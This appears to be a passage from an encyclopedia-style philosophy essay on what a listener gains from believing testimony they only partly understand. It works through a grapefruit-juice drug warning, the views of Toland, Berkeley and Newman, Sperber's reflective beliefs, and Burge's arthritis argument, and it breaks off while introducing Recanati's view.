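# What a Listener Gains from Believing Testimony They Do Not Understand

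## What can a listener fail to understand in what they are told?

Philosophers use "testimony" for any statement, spoken or written, that a listener accepts because a source says so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* defines it as occurring whenever one person tells another something, in court or not. Most people get their beliefs about history, science and medicine this way, and they accept much of it from doctors, teachers and priests whose words they only partly understand. Philosophers disagree about what such a listener gains.

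Suppose a pharmacist hands over a box of tablets and says, "Don't take this drug with grapefruit juice, because the juice inhibits CYP3A4." The explanation is correct. CYP3A4 is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and in the small intestine it helps break down many swallowed drugs. According to the US drug regulator's consumer advice page, the FDA's *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*, the juice can block the intestinal enzyme, so more of the drug enters the blood and stays in the body longer. With certain statins, which lower cholesterol, the excess raises the risk of liver and muscle damage that can lead to kidney failure. The compounds responsible are furanocoumarins, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Does Grapefruit Mess With Your Medicine?* explains.

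### Words, concepts and reasons

A customer may have no idea what a word means. If he has never heard of CYP3A4, the name is just a string of letters and digits to him. It could refer to a vitamin, a gene or a bacterium, and he has no reason to prefer one guess to another. He can still repeat the sentence to his wife and look the name up at home, but he cannot explain what the juice does or what it acts on.

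A listener can also half grasp a concept. Suppose a customer has heard that CYP3A4 is an enzyme and remembers from school that enzymes digest food. She thinks they act only on food, so she takes the pharmacist to mean that the juice will upset her digestion. She partly understands the word, since she could name an enzyme or two, knows that they do chemical work in the body, and would accept a chemist's correction, but she is wrong about how much the concept covers.

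A biology student may understand every word of the statement and still not see why it is true. She knows what an enzyme is and what it means to inhibit one, but she cannot explain how a fruit does this, or why blocking an enzyme in the gut should make a cholesterol tablet dangerous. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett takes up a similar case from earlier writers, in which someone knows that faulty wiring burned the house down but does not understand how faulty wiring could cause a fire.

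All of these customers can do the right thing. Poison Control's *Does grapefruit juice interact with medications?* advises people not to eat or drink grapefruit products if the bottle has a sticker warning about grapefruit, and they can follow this rule without knowing any biology. Someone who obeys the sticker is as safe from the interaction as a pharmacology professor who does the same.

The differences matter when the listener is in a situation the instruction did not cover. Suppose the customer has already washed his statin down with a large glass of the juice. If he has no idea what CYP3A4 is, he does not know whether the juice makes his dose too strong or too weak. He might guess that it weakens the drug and take a second tablet to make up for it, which adds to a dose that may already be too high. Someone who knows the mechanism would not make that guess.

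### The sentence and what it says

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. It can be true or false, and different sentences, in the same language or another, can express the same one. "Grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4" and its German translation are two sentences that express one proposition. Philosophers use the letter *p* to stand for any proposition. According to an entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition. That attitude is usually described as taking the proposition to be true, as it is in the encyclopedia's *Understanding* (2021). Belief in this sense is closer to being sure of something than to thinking it likely.

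Someone can grasp a proposition without having a sentence that expresses it adequately, or the reverse. Hazlett knows exactly where Traverse City, Michigan, is, but he can convey it only by pointing to a spot on his hand, which is shaped roughly like the state's Lower Peninsula. The customer who has never come across the name CYP3A4 has the opposite problem. He can repeat the sentence word for word, but he grasps no proposition, or at best a very thin one, such as that the juice does something to something.

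Believing that *p* is different from believing that the sentence "*p*" is true. Hazlett mentions the distinction only in a footnote, but much of the dispute about half-understood testimony depends on it. To believe that grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4, a person has to be able to think about the enzyme and what the juice does to it, whereas believing that the sentence is true requires thinking only about the sentence and about truth. A pharmacologist in Seoul who reads no English may have believed for years that the juice inhibits the enzyme without having any opinion about the English sentence. The puzzled customer has an opinion about the sentence but perhaps none about the enzyme.

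The two beliefs also support different conclusions. If the juice inhibits CYP3A4, and CYP3A4 breaks down the drug in the box, then the drug will build up in the blood. If the sentence "Grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4" is true, then anyone who denies it is mistaken, "true" is the right answer in an exam, and what the pharmacist said is true. To conclude from the truth of the sentence that the drug will build up, the customer would also need to know what the sentence means, and he doesn't.

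Does the customer also believe the proposition, in some weaker way? Heck (2012), answering a reader's question on a philosophy website, supposes that most people would find it obvious that one must understand a proposition to believe it. But by "understand" Heck means something like being able to take mental attitudes towards the proposition, and belief is one of those attitudes, so the requirement is close to trivial. It leaves open how well a person must understand the words before he can take any attitude to the proposition they express. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, argue that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber's account more easily allows that the customer believes what he is told. *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* counts as "reflective" those beliefs that a person holds because other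 beliefs support them, such as the belief that their source is reliable.

### Knowing, comprehending and understanding why

*The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the traditional definition: a person knows that *p* when *p* is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. A man who feels certain, for no particular reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

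Few epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) now think that these conditions are enough, because a justified belief can be true by luck. In the eighth century, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963. Suppose the pharmacist misreads the box, mistakes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, for the statin simvastatin, and warns the customer about grapefruit juice because it interacts with simvastatin. Nifedipine also interacts with the juice, so the customer's belief that this drug and the juice don't mix is true. He was reasonable to trust a pharmacist, but he is right by luck. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the definition, but none has won wide acceptance. For most purposes, knowledge can be roughly defined as true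 belief that is well grounded and not right by luck.

If knowing requires believing, and believing requires some grasp of what the words say, then the customer who has only a sentence does not know that the juice inhibits CYP3A4, however good the pharmacist is. A few philosophers deny that knowing requires believing. In Colin Radford's 1966 example, a man taking a history quiz gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing. He gets most of the other answers right too, so he evidently learned the facts and retained them. Radford concluded that the man knows the date without believing it. The example does little to show that the customer knows what he was told, though, because the man in the quiz understands his answer.

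"Understanding" is a slippery word here. Comprehension is grasping what a statement says; Hazlett calls it semantic understanding, and his examples include understanding what someone just said. Understanding why, or explanatory understanding, is grasping how the reasons or causes of a fact make it so, well enough to use them in new cases. The biology student at the counter has comprehension and lacks understanding why. (People also speak of understanding *that* a flight is late, but Hazlett takes this to be just another way of reporting that they know it.)

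We can test whether someone understands something by seeing how she handles new cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanic who understands how engines work can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Similarly, someone who understands why grapefruit juice is risky with simvastatin will wonder about related fruits, and the FDA does warn that Seville oranges, pomelos and tangelos might have the same effect. She can also see why two people on the same tablet may react differently, because some people have a lot of CYP3A4 in the intestine and others have only a little.

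Her understanding still has limits. Grapefruit juice *lowers* the amount of fexofenadine, a hay-fever drug, that reaches the blood. The juice interferes with transporters, proteins that help move the drug into cells for absorption. Orange and apple juice may also make the drug less effective. A listener who understands the CYP3A4 mechanism and applies it to every drug with a grapefruit warning will wrongly expect the juice to raise fexofenadine levels. Understanding why something happens therefore comes in degrees, and it is usually understanding of a particular mechanism. Philosophers also dispute whether a speaker can pass on this understanding just by telling someone, as they can with the time of a train.

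### Whether to trust the speaker

Besides comprehending what is said, anyone who learns something from testimony must work out what the speaker meant, despite accent, ambiguity and slips of the tongue, and assess how reliable and sincere the speaker is. Hazlett points out that each of these tasks can take intellectual work. How much assessment a listener should do is the oldest dispute in the subject.

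David Hume held in 1748 that people have no ground for relying on testimony except their experience that reports usually match the facts. His successors are called reductionists because they think justification by testimony reduces to justification by perception, memory and inference. They think a listener needs positive reasons to regard the speaker as reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that children trust, by natural design, before they have any experience to go on. Anti-reductionists accordingly think a listener has a default right to believe what people say unless there is a defeater, which is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Learning that the woman behind the counter has no training and borrowed the white coat would be a defeater.

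Reductionists and anti-reductionists accuse each other of getting ordinary cases wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects the standard objections. Anti-reductionism lets a reader believe an anonymous blogger as long as nothing counts against him, which looks gullible. If reductionism is right, it is hard to see how a three-year-old could be justified in believing her parents, or a traveller newly arrived in a foreign country in believing a stranger's directions to the hotel. Jennifer Lackey's compromise requires that the speaker be reliable, and that the listener have only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational.

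Some philosophers build part of the answer into the definition of testimony. C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if it is evidence for what it states and the speaker has the relevant competence, authority or credentials. By that definition, a man in the queue who repeats the grapefruit warning with no idea whether it is right would not be testifying. Critics reply that someone whom everyone knows to be hopeless on the subject still testifies when he announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time, even though his word is not evidence that they do. A broader definition seems preferable, because it separates the question of what someone is doing when he tells people things from the question of whether they should believe him.

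A pharmacist is an easy case for either side, since most customers have some reason to trust one and no reason not to. Poor comprehension creates a difficulty that neither view removes. A customer who cannot follow the claim cannot test it against his other beliefs, so whatever supports his trust has to concern the speaker. He is also less able to notice errors. If the pharmacist had mistakenly said that CYP3A4 inhibits the juice, the biology student would have questioned it, but this customer would have accepted it. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require listeners to stay alert for defeaters. A listener who does not understand the words can watch the speaker's manner and the circumstances, but he will miss most of the warning signs in the content.

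The listener may gain only a sentence that he holds true and can repeat to someone better informed. If a slight grasp of the words is enough for belief, he may gain a belief about the juice and the enzyme, and that belief may amount to knowledge if it is well grounded and not right by luck. He might also come to understand why, though one short remark at a counter seems unlikely to give him much of that understanding. He also gains guidance on what to do, but he could have got that from the sticker without hearing about enzymes, and it served him well only until he had drunk the juice.

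## Can a person believe a statement they cannot make sense of?

The customer who cannot make sense of the sentence "Grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4" may still insist that he believes it. Christians and their critics argued long ago about people in his position. Many churchgoers who recited that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one professed not to understand it, and the question was whether they believed it or only said it.

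### Blictri, grace and lucerne

The Irish free-thinker John Toland thought that people who claim to believe a statement they cannot understand only say they believe it. He argued in *Christianity Not Mysterious* (1696) that people can believe or deny only what they have some idea of, so whoever tells us something new, God included, has to use intelligible words. On his view, someone who says that a ball is white and black at once has said nothing, and a doctrine he cannot conceive can no more influence his actions than a prayer in an unknown language can stir his devotion. In an example quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Toland, John (1670–1722)*, he asks whether a man could fairly think himself wiser than his neighbours if he had infallible assurance that something called a Blictri exists but no idea what a Blictri is.

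Toland allowed belief without complete understanding. He said he understood nothing better than the table he was writing on, though he could not count the parts it might be divided into. But he required more than intelligible words. He refused to believe anything purely on a speaker's word, and he said the ground of his persuasion was his own clear conception of what the speaker said. This is too strong, because a clear idea of a claim lets a listener consider it but gives him no reason to accept it. If a man announces that he has found a treasure, his listener conceives it perfectly well, but the man may be lying, as Toland himself admits. Toland's other point, that without any idea there seems to be nothing to accept, is harder to dismiss.

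This rested on a theory of language, taken mainly from John Locke, in which words are signs of ideas and a word that suggests no idea has no meaning. In George Berkeley's dialogue *Alciphron* (1732), the free-thinker Alciphron applies the theory to the word "grace", meaning God's influence in replacing bad habits with good ones. He finds that he has no idea of grace, so he concludes that nobody can assent to statements about it or have faith in it.

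Euphranor, who speaks for Berkeley, points out that card players use counters in place of money without thinking, at every turn, of the sum each counter stands for. Words can work in the same way, and they can also guide conduct or arouse feelings without bringing ideas to mind. Euphranor then asks Alciphron to close his eyes and form an idea of physical force, apart from bodies, motion and effects. Alciphron tries and gives up. Yet mechanics contains useful theorems about force. For instance, a body under two forces at once travels the diagonal of a parallelogram in the time it would take to travel the sides under each force separately. People use such theorems to build engines. If they can accept truths about force without a distinct idea of it, Berkeley sees no reason why they cannot do the same with grace. They can believe in the Trinity too, provided the doctrine produces love, hope,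 gratitude and obedience in them.

The counters give Berkeley limited support, because a player can exchange them for money at the end of the game. Berkeley himself says that a speaker must be able to replace signs with things or ideas when the occasion arises, and the customer cannot do this with "CYP3A4". Berkeley needs a sign that nobody can replace with a thing or an idea. He finds one in algebra, where the square root of a negative number is useful in calculation although nobody can form an idea of such a quantity. But algebra has exact rules for that sign, so anyone who has learned them knows what follows from a formula that contains it, whereas the worshipper has rules for living but hardly any for inference.

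Conduct is also a poor guide to which statement someone believes. The customer who avoids the juice because it "inhibits CYP3A4" would have avoided it just as carefully if the pharmacist had said it *activates* CYP3A4. Berkeley gives good reasons to think that words can matter to people who have no ideas to go with them, but it doesn't follow that these people believe the statements the words express.

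John Henry Newman, the Catholic theologian, took a middle position in his *Grammar of Assent* (1870). He held that a person must grasp the predicate of a statement to assent to it, but need not know the subject, because the predicate explains it. In the chapter *Assent considered as Apprehensive*, a child asks what lucerne (alfalfa, a fodder plant) is. If the answer is "Lucern is medicago sativa, of the class Diadelphia and order Decandria," the child can obediently repeat it like a parrot, but he asserts the statement without assenting to it. If someone tells him instead that lucerne is food for cattle, and shows him cows grazing in a meadow, he can assent even if he has never seen the plant.

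The child can still assent to "That lucern is medicago sativa is true", since he understands "is true" well enough. He can also accept, on his mother's word, that a line of Shakespeare he has learned by heart is true and beautiful, though he does not understand it. Newman thus separates believing that *p* from believing that "*p*" is true, and holds that a child who does not understand *p* can still do the second. He also describes a third assent, to the mother's truthfulness, which is the most vivid of the three. The child would lay down his life for her honesty, if he were old enough to say so, but not for the truth of the botanical statement.

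The preacher John Nelson Darby, in *Remarks on an "Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent"*, called the point about unknown subjects "childishly fallacious". A milder objection is that Newman's rule depends on word order. "Grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4" and "CYP3A4 is inhibited by grapefruit juice" express the same proposition, but the strange name is part of the predicate in the first sentence and the subject of the second. By Newman's rule the customer could assent to the second sentence but not the first, which can't be right. However, the distinction between assenting to a statement and assenting to its truth does not need the rule.

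### Sperber's two kinds of belief

Sperber (1997) treats the source's word as part of the belief itself, whereas Newman treated the mother's word as something that accompanies the child's assent to the botany. Sperber compares "belief" to "jade", which names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ chemically. He thinks "belief" likewise covers two kinds of mental state.

He begins by saying that any creature needs a store of representations it treats as facts in order to adjust its behaviour to its surroundings. He calls this store a data-base. When a representation of an approaching cat enters a mouse's store, the mouse flees. People have such a store too, and they freely use whatever is in it as premises when they reason or decide what to do. The representations in it are intuitive beliefs. A person can hold one without thinking about how she came by it, or even being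 able to.

A mental label could not replace the store. Suppose Mary's belief that it is raining consisted in her thinking "I believe that it is raining". She could also entertain that thought as a fantasy or a wish, so she would have to believe the thought as well. That would take another label, and so on without end. At some point a representation has to count as a belief just because it is in the store.

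People can also think about representations. Mary may believe that Peter believes the Earth is flat, that John said the Earth is flat, and that the hypothesis that the Earth is flat is absurd. All three beliefs contain the claim that the Earth is flat, but she doesn't believe the claim itself, because it occurs only inside them. She can still reason from it by taking the claim on its own, inferring that the Earth is not spherical, and concluding that Peter believes the Earth is not spherical.

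Sometimes the surrounding belief supports the claim inside it, as in Sperber's examples "It has been proven that…" and "It is a scientific fact that…". He calls this a validating context and writes the whole belief as V(R), where R is the claim and V is the context that supports it. The believer holds V(R) as an intuitive belief. She therefore also takes R to be true, and she will assert R and agree when others assert it. R is then a reflective belief, which means that she holds it by way of a belief about it, though she need not have reflected on it much.

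People usually acquire reflective beliefs from what others tell them. A traveller asks a railway clerk about the last Sunday train to Oxford, and the clerk says that it leaves at 11:45. The traveller now believes that the clerk said this and can be trusted on such matters, which gives him a reflective belief about the train. He probably also stores the time in memory as a plain fact, so that he holds the belief in both forms. Months later he may remember the time but not that anyone told him. According to Sperber, when his companion asks about the train and the traveller answers "11:45", he is speaking on the clerk's authority.

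Young Lisa's science teacher tells her, "There are millions of suns in the universe." Until now she has thought "Sun" was the name of one object. She trusts the teacher and can work out that suns must be something like the Sun, but she realises that he means something more specific. Sperber credits her with three intuitive beliefs: the teacher said that there are millions of "suns"; there are millions of Sun-like things; and there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. She lacks the concept she would need to believe the teacher's own claim intuitively, so she holds it reflectively. She still understands it well enough to conclude that there are many suns.

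Bob, by contrast, knows every word when his Sunday School teacher tells him that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one, but he can't combine the words into anything definite. His store contains the thought that the teacher said this and that it must be true, "whatever this means". Yet he will tell anyone who asks that he believes the three are one.

The pharmacist's customer is like Lisa but has less information. He believes that the pharmacist, who knows about drugs, said that the juice inhibits "CYP3A4", whatever that is.

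### Claims that stay in quotation marks

The case of the railway clerk suggests an objection. If someone believes what a trusted source said, surely he adds the claim itself to his other beliefs. Reflective belief would then be only a brief stage on the way to ordinary belief. Sperber uses the term "disquotational incontinence" for the general view that any claim held in a validating context also comes to be believed without that context. Its defenders can argue that someone who thinks a source is right about R is disposed to infer R, since it is unclear what thinking the source right would otherwise mean. Sperber grants that whatever a person is disposed to infer spontaneously from his intuitive beliefs is also an intuitive belief of his, so R would be one too.

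Sperber replies first that his opponents need an extra mechanism. Everyone agrees that people have a store of beliefs and can think about representations, and this is already enough for them to doubt a claim, accept it for the sake of argument, or hold it true because of its source. To rule out the last of these as a lasting state, his opponents need a mechanism that systematically turns every claim held true because of its source into a plain belief. He then gives two arguments that no such mechanism exists.

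One argument is that the mind keeps poorly understood statements apart from plain facts because reasoning from them is risky. If Bob's mind treated "the Father and the Son are one" as a plain fact, he would reason from it as he does from a train's departure time. Suppose he also hears that the Father sent the Son into the world. He might conclude that someone sent himself, or he might never notice that the two statements seem to conflict, because he doesn't know what "are one" commits him to. Contradictions could build up undetected, so a well-designed mind would keep such claims apart. Sperber still finds this argument reasonable but admits that it is not compelling, because the mind may be badly designed.

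His other argument is about what a mind can represent. He describes thought as if it used an inner language, but he says the argument requires only that the mind's stock of concepts be limited at any given time. Written language uses quotation marks to get around its limits. An English speaker can report that a German praised her "Gemütlichkeit" without having a word of her own for it. Thought needs a similar device for concepts that a person has met but not mastered. Lisa can therefore think about the teacher's concept of a sun, but she can't yet use it in her own thinking, so she can't represent the claim outside its validating context.

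A weakness in this argument is that Lisa does intuitively believe that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. This belief is about the universe, not only about the teacher's words. A defender of incontinence might say that when a listener lacks a word, forming such a belief is all it takes to drop the claim into the store. But her belief mentions the teacher, and the teacher's claim didn't. An astronomer who has never met him believes that there are millions of suns without having any view about his vocabulary. (François Recanati, a philosopher of language, has suggested that a listener can borrow a word's content from the speaker.) So Sperber seems to be right that Lisa cannot store the claim itself. One such case is enough to refute the view that *every* claim with a voucher drops into the store, although it leaves open how many do.

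Someone might object that neither child believes what the teacher said, because believing a statement requires properly understanding it. Sperber answers that, by this standard, much of what anthropologists and historians of ideas study would not count as belief. No one could believe holy mysteries, which by definition exceed human understanding. He sees a drawback in talking this way and no explanatory benefit. He would not much mind a better vocabulary, though, since his claim is that there are two ways of holding something true, whatever people call them.

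That concession makes the objection less damaging, but he still has to explain how little understanding is enough, since any string of sounds can go inside quotation marks. Sperber distinguishes Lisa from someone who repeats a Latin formula without understanding it, because Lisa draws some consequences from what she says. By this test, the customer understands just about enough if he concludes that the juice does something to something in his body. If he concludes only that the pharmacist said something true, he is like Newman's parrot, except that he has an opinion about the sentence.

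### Theorems, chess and negative numbers

Half-understood claims are the best evidence for reflective belief, but Sperber doesn't think they are the only examples. He holds that scientists believe most of science reflectively, including the parts they understand. He bases this on how people reason with such claims. Most people who know what a prime factor is can find that 9139 = 13 × 19 × 37 only by laborious calculation. A beginner who understands checkmate has to try one move after another to see that a king and two knights cannot force it, while an expert may see this at once. The beginner can use the concept only by deliberately applying a rule, and scientists often use their concepts in the same way. Their beliefs usually rest on an argument or a demonstration that they have to think through.

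Concepts can also become more or less intuitive over time. We once had to think about whether a number was odd or even, and now we recognise it immediately. But a pupil who has always had an intuitive sense of weight may lose it for a while when a teacher insists on distinguishing weight from mass.

The validating context of a belief can change while its content stays the same. A student may believe a theorem because her teacher says that it is one. Later she follows the proof and believes the theorem on that basis instead. The theorem is the same, but she would now keep her belief even if the teacher turned out to be a fraud. Mathematicians as a group went through something similar with Fermat's conjecture, which says that for *n* > 2 the equation *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solution in nonzero whole numbers. Even before a proof arrived in 1994, they were surer of it than most people are of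 most facts. After the proof, they could use it as a premise in proving other theorems, and the consequences they had already derived from it became theorems too.

Sperber's 2010 post on the website Cognition and Culture, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, restates an older distinction between how a person holds a belief and how well she understands it. It calls a content "propositional" if the believer knows well enough what it presupposes and entails in ordinary situations, and "semi-propositional" if she only half understands it and so is unsure what it commits her to. The label depends on the person, so "Grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4" is propositional for a pharmacologist and semi-propositional for the customer. The biology student understands the statement but accepts it on the pharmacist's authority, so her belief can be reflective even though its content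 is propositional.

Sperber's example of the half-understood kind is a child who hears for the first time that there are negative numbers. They do not fit her idea of numbers, but her teacher says they exist, and she goes along with it. After enough exercises, she may use them without having to think about what they are. If an adult tells her that God is everywhere, however, no amount of practice will make the statement clear to her. In both cases, Sperber claims, she cannot begin with an intuitive belief. People never hold semi-propositional contents intuitively, because a reasoner who doesn't know what follows from a claim gets stuck when she tries to use it as a premise.

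### Witches, compost and rum

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch had been disputing this with Sperber for years. Bloch maintained that the Zande, a people of central Africa, find witches as obvious a part of the world as cows, and he saw no sign that they needed anyone to vouch for either. Sperber replied that a belief can feel self-evident without being intuitive in his sense. He argued that the Zande have some awareness of their reasons for believing in witches, such as the authority of diviners, and that they have nothing comparable for cows.

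*Doubting among the Zafimaniry* (2010), published in Cognition and Culture, describes group discussions that Bloch held with Zafimaniry villagers during fieldwork in Madagascar in 2003. The villagers were certain that creatures can think without language. They pointed to a deaf man in the village who could not speak, and to pigs that come running when someone carries out a basket of taro, because they expect peelings. They said fleas think too, since they hide in the seams of clothes. One man argued, not very seriously, that trees think, since their roots seek out wet soil, and everyone enjoyed his argument.

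Then Bloch asked about sleep. The villagers told him that a sleeper is "as if dead" and that the dead do not think. He asked how ancestors could then come in dreams to request rituals. The villagers went quiet, and some called the subject difficult. A senior man suggested that another person's spirit could be active in the sleeper's head, and the others nodded. Later an elder from another village disputed much of this, including the usual word for the spirits. They nodded at him too, but afterwards kept using the usual word. Bloch concluded that the villagers were in doubt, expected to remain in doubt, and were leaving the question to people in authority.

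Sperber thought this fit his own theory. On his reading, the villagers accepted their beliefs about ancestors on authority, and Bloch's questions exposed how little definite content those beliefs had. The villagers were unsure what the beliefs meant, but not whether to hold them. In the comments, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy asked how anyone could tell, since people who fall silent might only half understand a belief, or might understand it perfectly well and be less sure of it. Sperber agreed that conversation and silence do not reveal how people understand and believe a particular content. He was right, but this also means that the villagers' silence can't be used to choose between his account and Bloch's.

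Bloch replied with an example from his garden. He puts compost on his cabbages without thinking about why. If they fail, he realises that he cannot explain the connection, and when he asks a biochemist, he understands only the advice about what to do. He then imagines that he believes in ancestors and pours a little rum on the ground before he drinks. When he falls ill, he asks a wise man and half understands the answer. Bloch sees no real difference between the two cases. He wrote that a belief of either kind becomes reflective and half understood when it is examined, because people always live in a "semi-propositional world".

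Sperber accepted part of this. Anyone can start looking for reasons for an intuitive belief, and then holds it reflectively too. But it takes much more examination to discover that one never understood the belief. People use the word "know" competently to decide whom to trust, even though philosophers have shown how hard it is to define. A creature that only half understood everything around it would not survive for long.

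He also thought compost was a poor example, because he had used it partly out of deference and partly to be like other people who used it. He proposed the example of watering plants instead. If gardeners heard of a society with the same climate where nobody waters plants, they would not believe it, or would expect the plants to do badly. People who pour rum would not be surprised to hear of a society where nobody does, and would not infer that the society must suffer misfortune.

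This is Sperber's best reply to Bloch, because it describes a testable difference in what people infer. He gave no data, however, and the contrast has another explanation. A woman may know as a plain fact that her grandmother can't stand lilies, and not be surprised when other families bring lilies to their grandmothers. Likewise, a man who takes it as plain fact that *his* ancestors want rum need not expect other people's ancestors to want it. A better test would be to find out what he infers about his own family when someone forgets the rum, and whether he reaches a point where he can't infer anything more.

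A year later Deroy offered a counterexample that did not involve authority. She observed in *Fast lemons and intuitive beliefs* (Cognition and Culture, 2011) that most people will say at once that lemons are fast rather than slow. Similarly, nearly everyone asked to match the names "Kiki" and "Bouba" to two shapes gives "Kiki" to the spiky one. These answers are effortless and widely shared, yet no one can say what would make it true that a lemon is fast. They look like intuitive beliefs with an indeterminate content. Paulo Sousa objected that choosing the better of two options does not amount to believing it. Deroy replied that people give the same answers years later, but people still do not use these answers as premises. Nobody concludes that a lemon would reach the bottom of a hill before a plum. The answers are therefore not beliefs in Sperber's sense, and they do not refute his claim.

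In *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, the psychologist György Gergely asked Sperber a harder question, whether a reflective believer must remember who vouched for the claim. Small children are notoriously bad at remembering where they learned things. Sperber answered that the believer need only go on believing that the source, whoever it was, had authority, and that "everybody says so" can serve as a validating context. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the validating context may now be so vague that the believer would never mention it.

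It does give different predictions for the traveller and the pharmacist's customer. The traveller can forget the clerk and still keep the time of the train as a plain fact. If the customer forgets the pharmacist, he still needs to believe that somebody who knew about drugs made the statement, because otherwise he has only a name he cannot use.

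## What is a belief about when the listener only half grasps its key word?

The pharmacist's customer believes that the juice inhibits "CYP3A4", but he doesn't know that CYP3A4 is an enzyme in his gut. His belief might still be about the enzyme, in which case he believes the same thing as the pharmacist but understands it less well. Or it might only be about a name she used, in which case he believes something different from what she told him.

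Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using a different medical word, "arthritis", because the American philosopher Tyler Burge used it to argue that what a person thinks depends partly on what other people mean by their words.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it. He thinks it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better than cancer of the liver. He also believes it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition he could have found in any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Before he saw the doctor, then, he falsely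 believed that he had arthritis in his thigh.

In the second step, Burge changes the community but keeps the man the same. He has the same body, diseases and aches, and has heard and spoken the same words at the same times. But the doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople around him also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints. This difference in usage has no effect on him until he tells the doctor about his thigh.

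In the third step, Burge argues that the man in the imagined community has no beliefs about arthritis. The word doesn't mean arthritis where he lives, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he means a wider class of ailments and may be right, whereas the man in our community is wrong when he says the same words. So their beliefs differ in content, although everything inside them is the same. Burge attributes this difference to their social surroundings.

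Burge's general view, called anti-individualism, is that a thinker's surroundings help determine what he thinks. Individualists hold that the content of a thought depends only on what is inside the thinker. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, philosophers commonly rejected anti-individualism when he first proposed it, but by the early twenty-first century few denied it. Burge's argument is still not a proof, because its third step is an interpretation of the imagined case. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, defends Burge but grants that an individualist can interpret the case differently without contradiction. The individualist must then reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say about one another's beliefs.

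### What counts as incomplete understanding

The argument works only if a person can think with a concept he has not fully mastered. Burge called this incomplete understanding and thought it was common. His other examples include "brisket", "contract" and "sofa", and he said drawing up a longer list would be "largely a matter of patience".

The philosopher Kent Bach replied that he could see how someone might use a *word* he incompletely understood, but had no idea what it would be to think with a *concept* he incompletely understood. For Bach, having a concept is being able to think with it, and he did not see what understanding it could add. One natural answer is that a thinker incompletely understands a concept when he lacks a correct definition of it. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, sets out a reply that a critic could make, though he goes on to argue against it. The reply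 is that looking for a definition means reflecting on a concept one already uses, so failing to find the right one seems to presuppose having the concept. A student who defines "valid argument" badly may still recognise valid arguments perfectly well. Burge's patient has a different problem, since he applies "arthritis" to something that isn't arthritis.

*Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* (Abath 2020) sets out Christopher Peacocke's answer, which was to separate mastering a concept from meeting the conditions under which others can truly say that one has a belief involving it. For "red", a person meets those conditions if he sincerely asserts a sentence containing the word, knows at least minimally what kind of word it is (a colour word, say), and defers to his community about its use. By a similar standard, the customer who knows that CYP3A4 is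 an enzyme but thinks enzymes act only on food can have beliefs about it. It is less clear whether the customer who can't tell if the name belongs to a vitamin, a gene or a bacterium can have such beliefs.

Burge later distinguished a concept from a thinker's conception of it, which is roughly what the thinker would say if asked to explain it. The patient has the concept of arthritis but a mistaken conception of it. Abath finds both distinctions underdeveloped and suggests that we talk instead about knowing in part what something is. It makes no sense to say that Alice knows in part *that* Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*, but she can know in part *what* arthritis is, and her doctor can know it better. Burge's patient has several true answers to the question "What is arthritis?" and one false one. This account describes him clearly and explains why understanding of this kind comes in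 degrees, but it is less informative about a listener who has hardly any answers.

Burge later showed that the argument does not depend on misunderstanding. Suppose a man can tell sofas from other objects and knows what everyone says about them, but comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious artefacts. He proposes sensible ways to test this. Now imagine his physical double in a place where the things that look like sofas *are* religious artefacts and would usually collapse if anyone sat on them. The double has the same suspicion about those objects, and he is right. Sawyer points out that the first man understands the word "sofa" but has a wrong theory of sofas. If so, thought can depend on a thinker's surroundings even when his understanding is complete, and Bach's complaint does not defeat anti-individualism. The complaint still matters for testimony, because the listener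 does not understand the word.

### A patient with no idea what arthritis is

Recanati (2000) makes Burge's case harder in *Deferential Concepts*. A doctor examines a woman and says, "You have arthritis." She goes home and tells her husband, "I have arthritis," but she has no idea what arthritis is. Does she believe that she has it?

Keith Donnellan suggested in 1993 that she believes only that she has some ailment called "arthritis". On this metalinguistic reading, where the belief is partly about a word, the public language determines what her sentence means, but that meaning is not what she believes. She would be rather like Newman's child, who can assent to the truth of the botanical statement about lucerne but not to the statement itself.

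Recanati thinks the patient believes the same proposition as her doctor, that she has arthritis. He has to explain how she can, since a belief about arthritis must contain a concept of arthritis and she seems to have none. He answers that she does have a concept of arthritis, though not the ordinary one.

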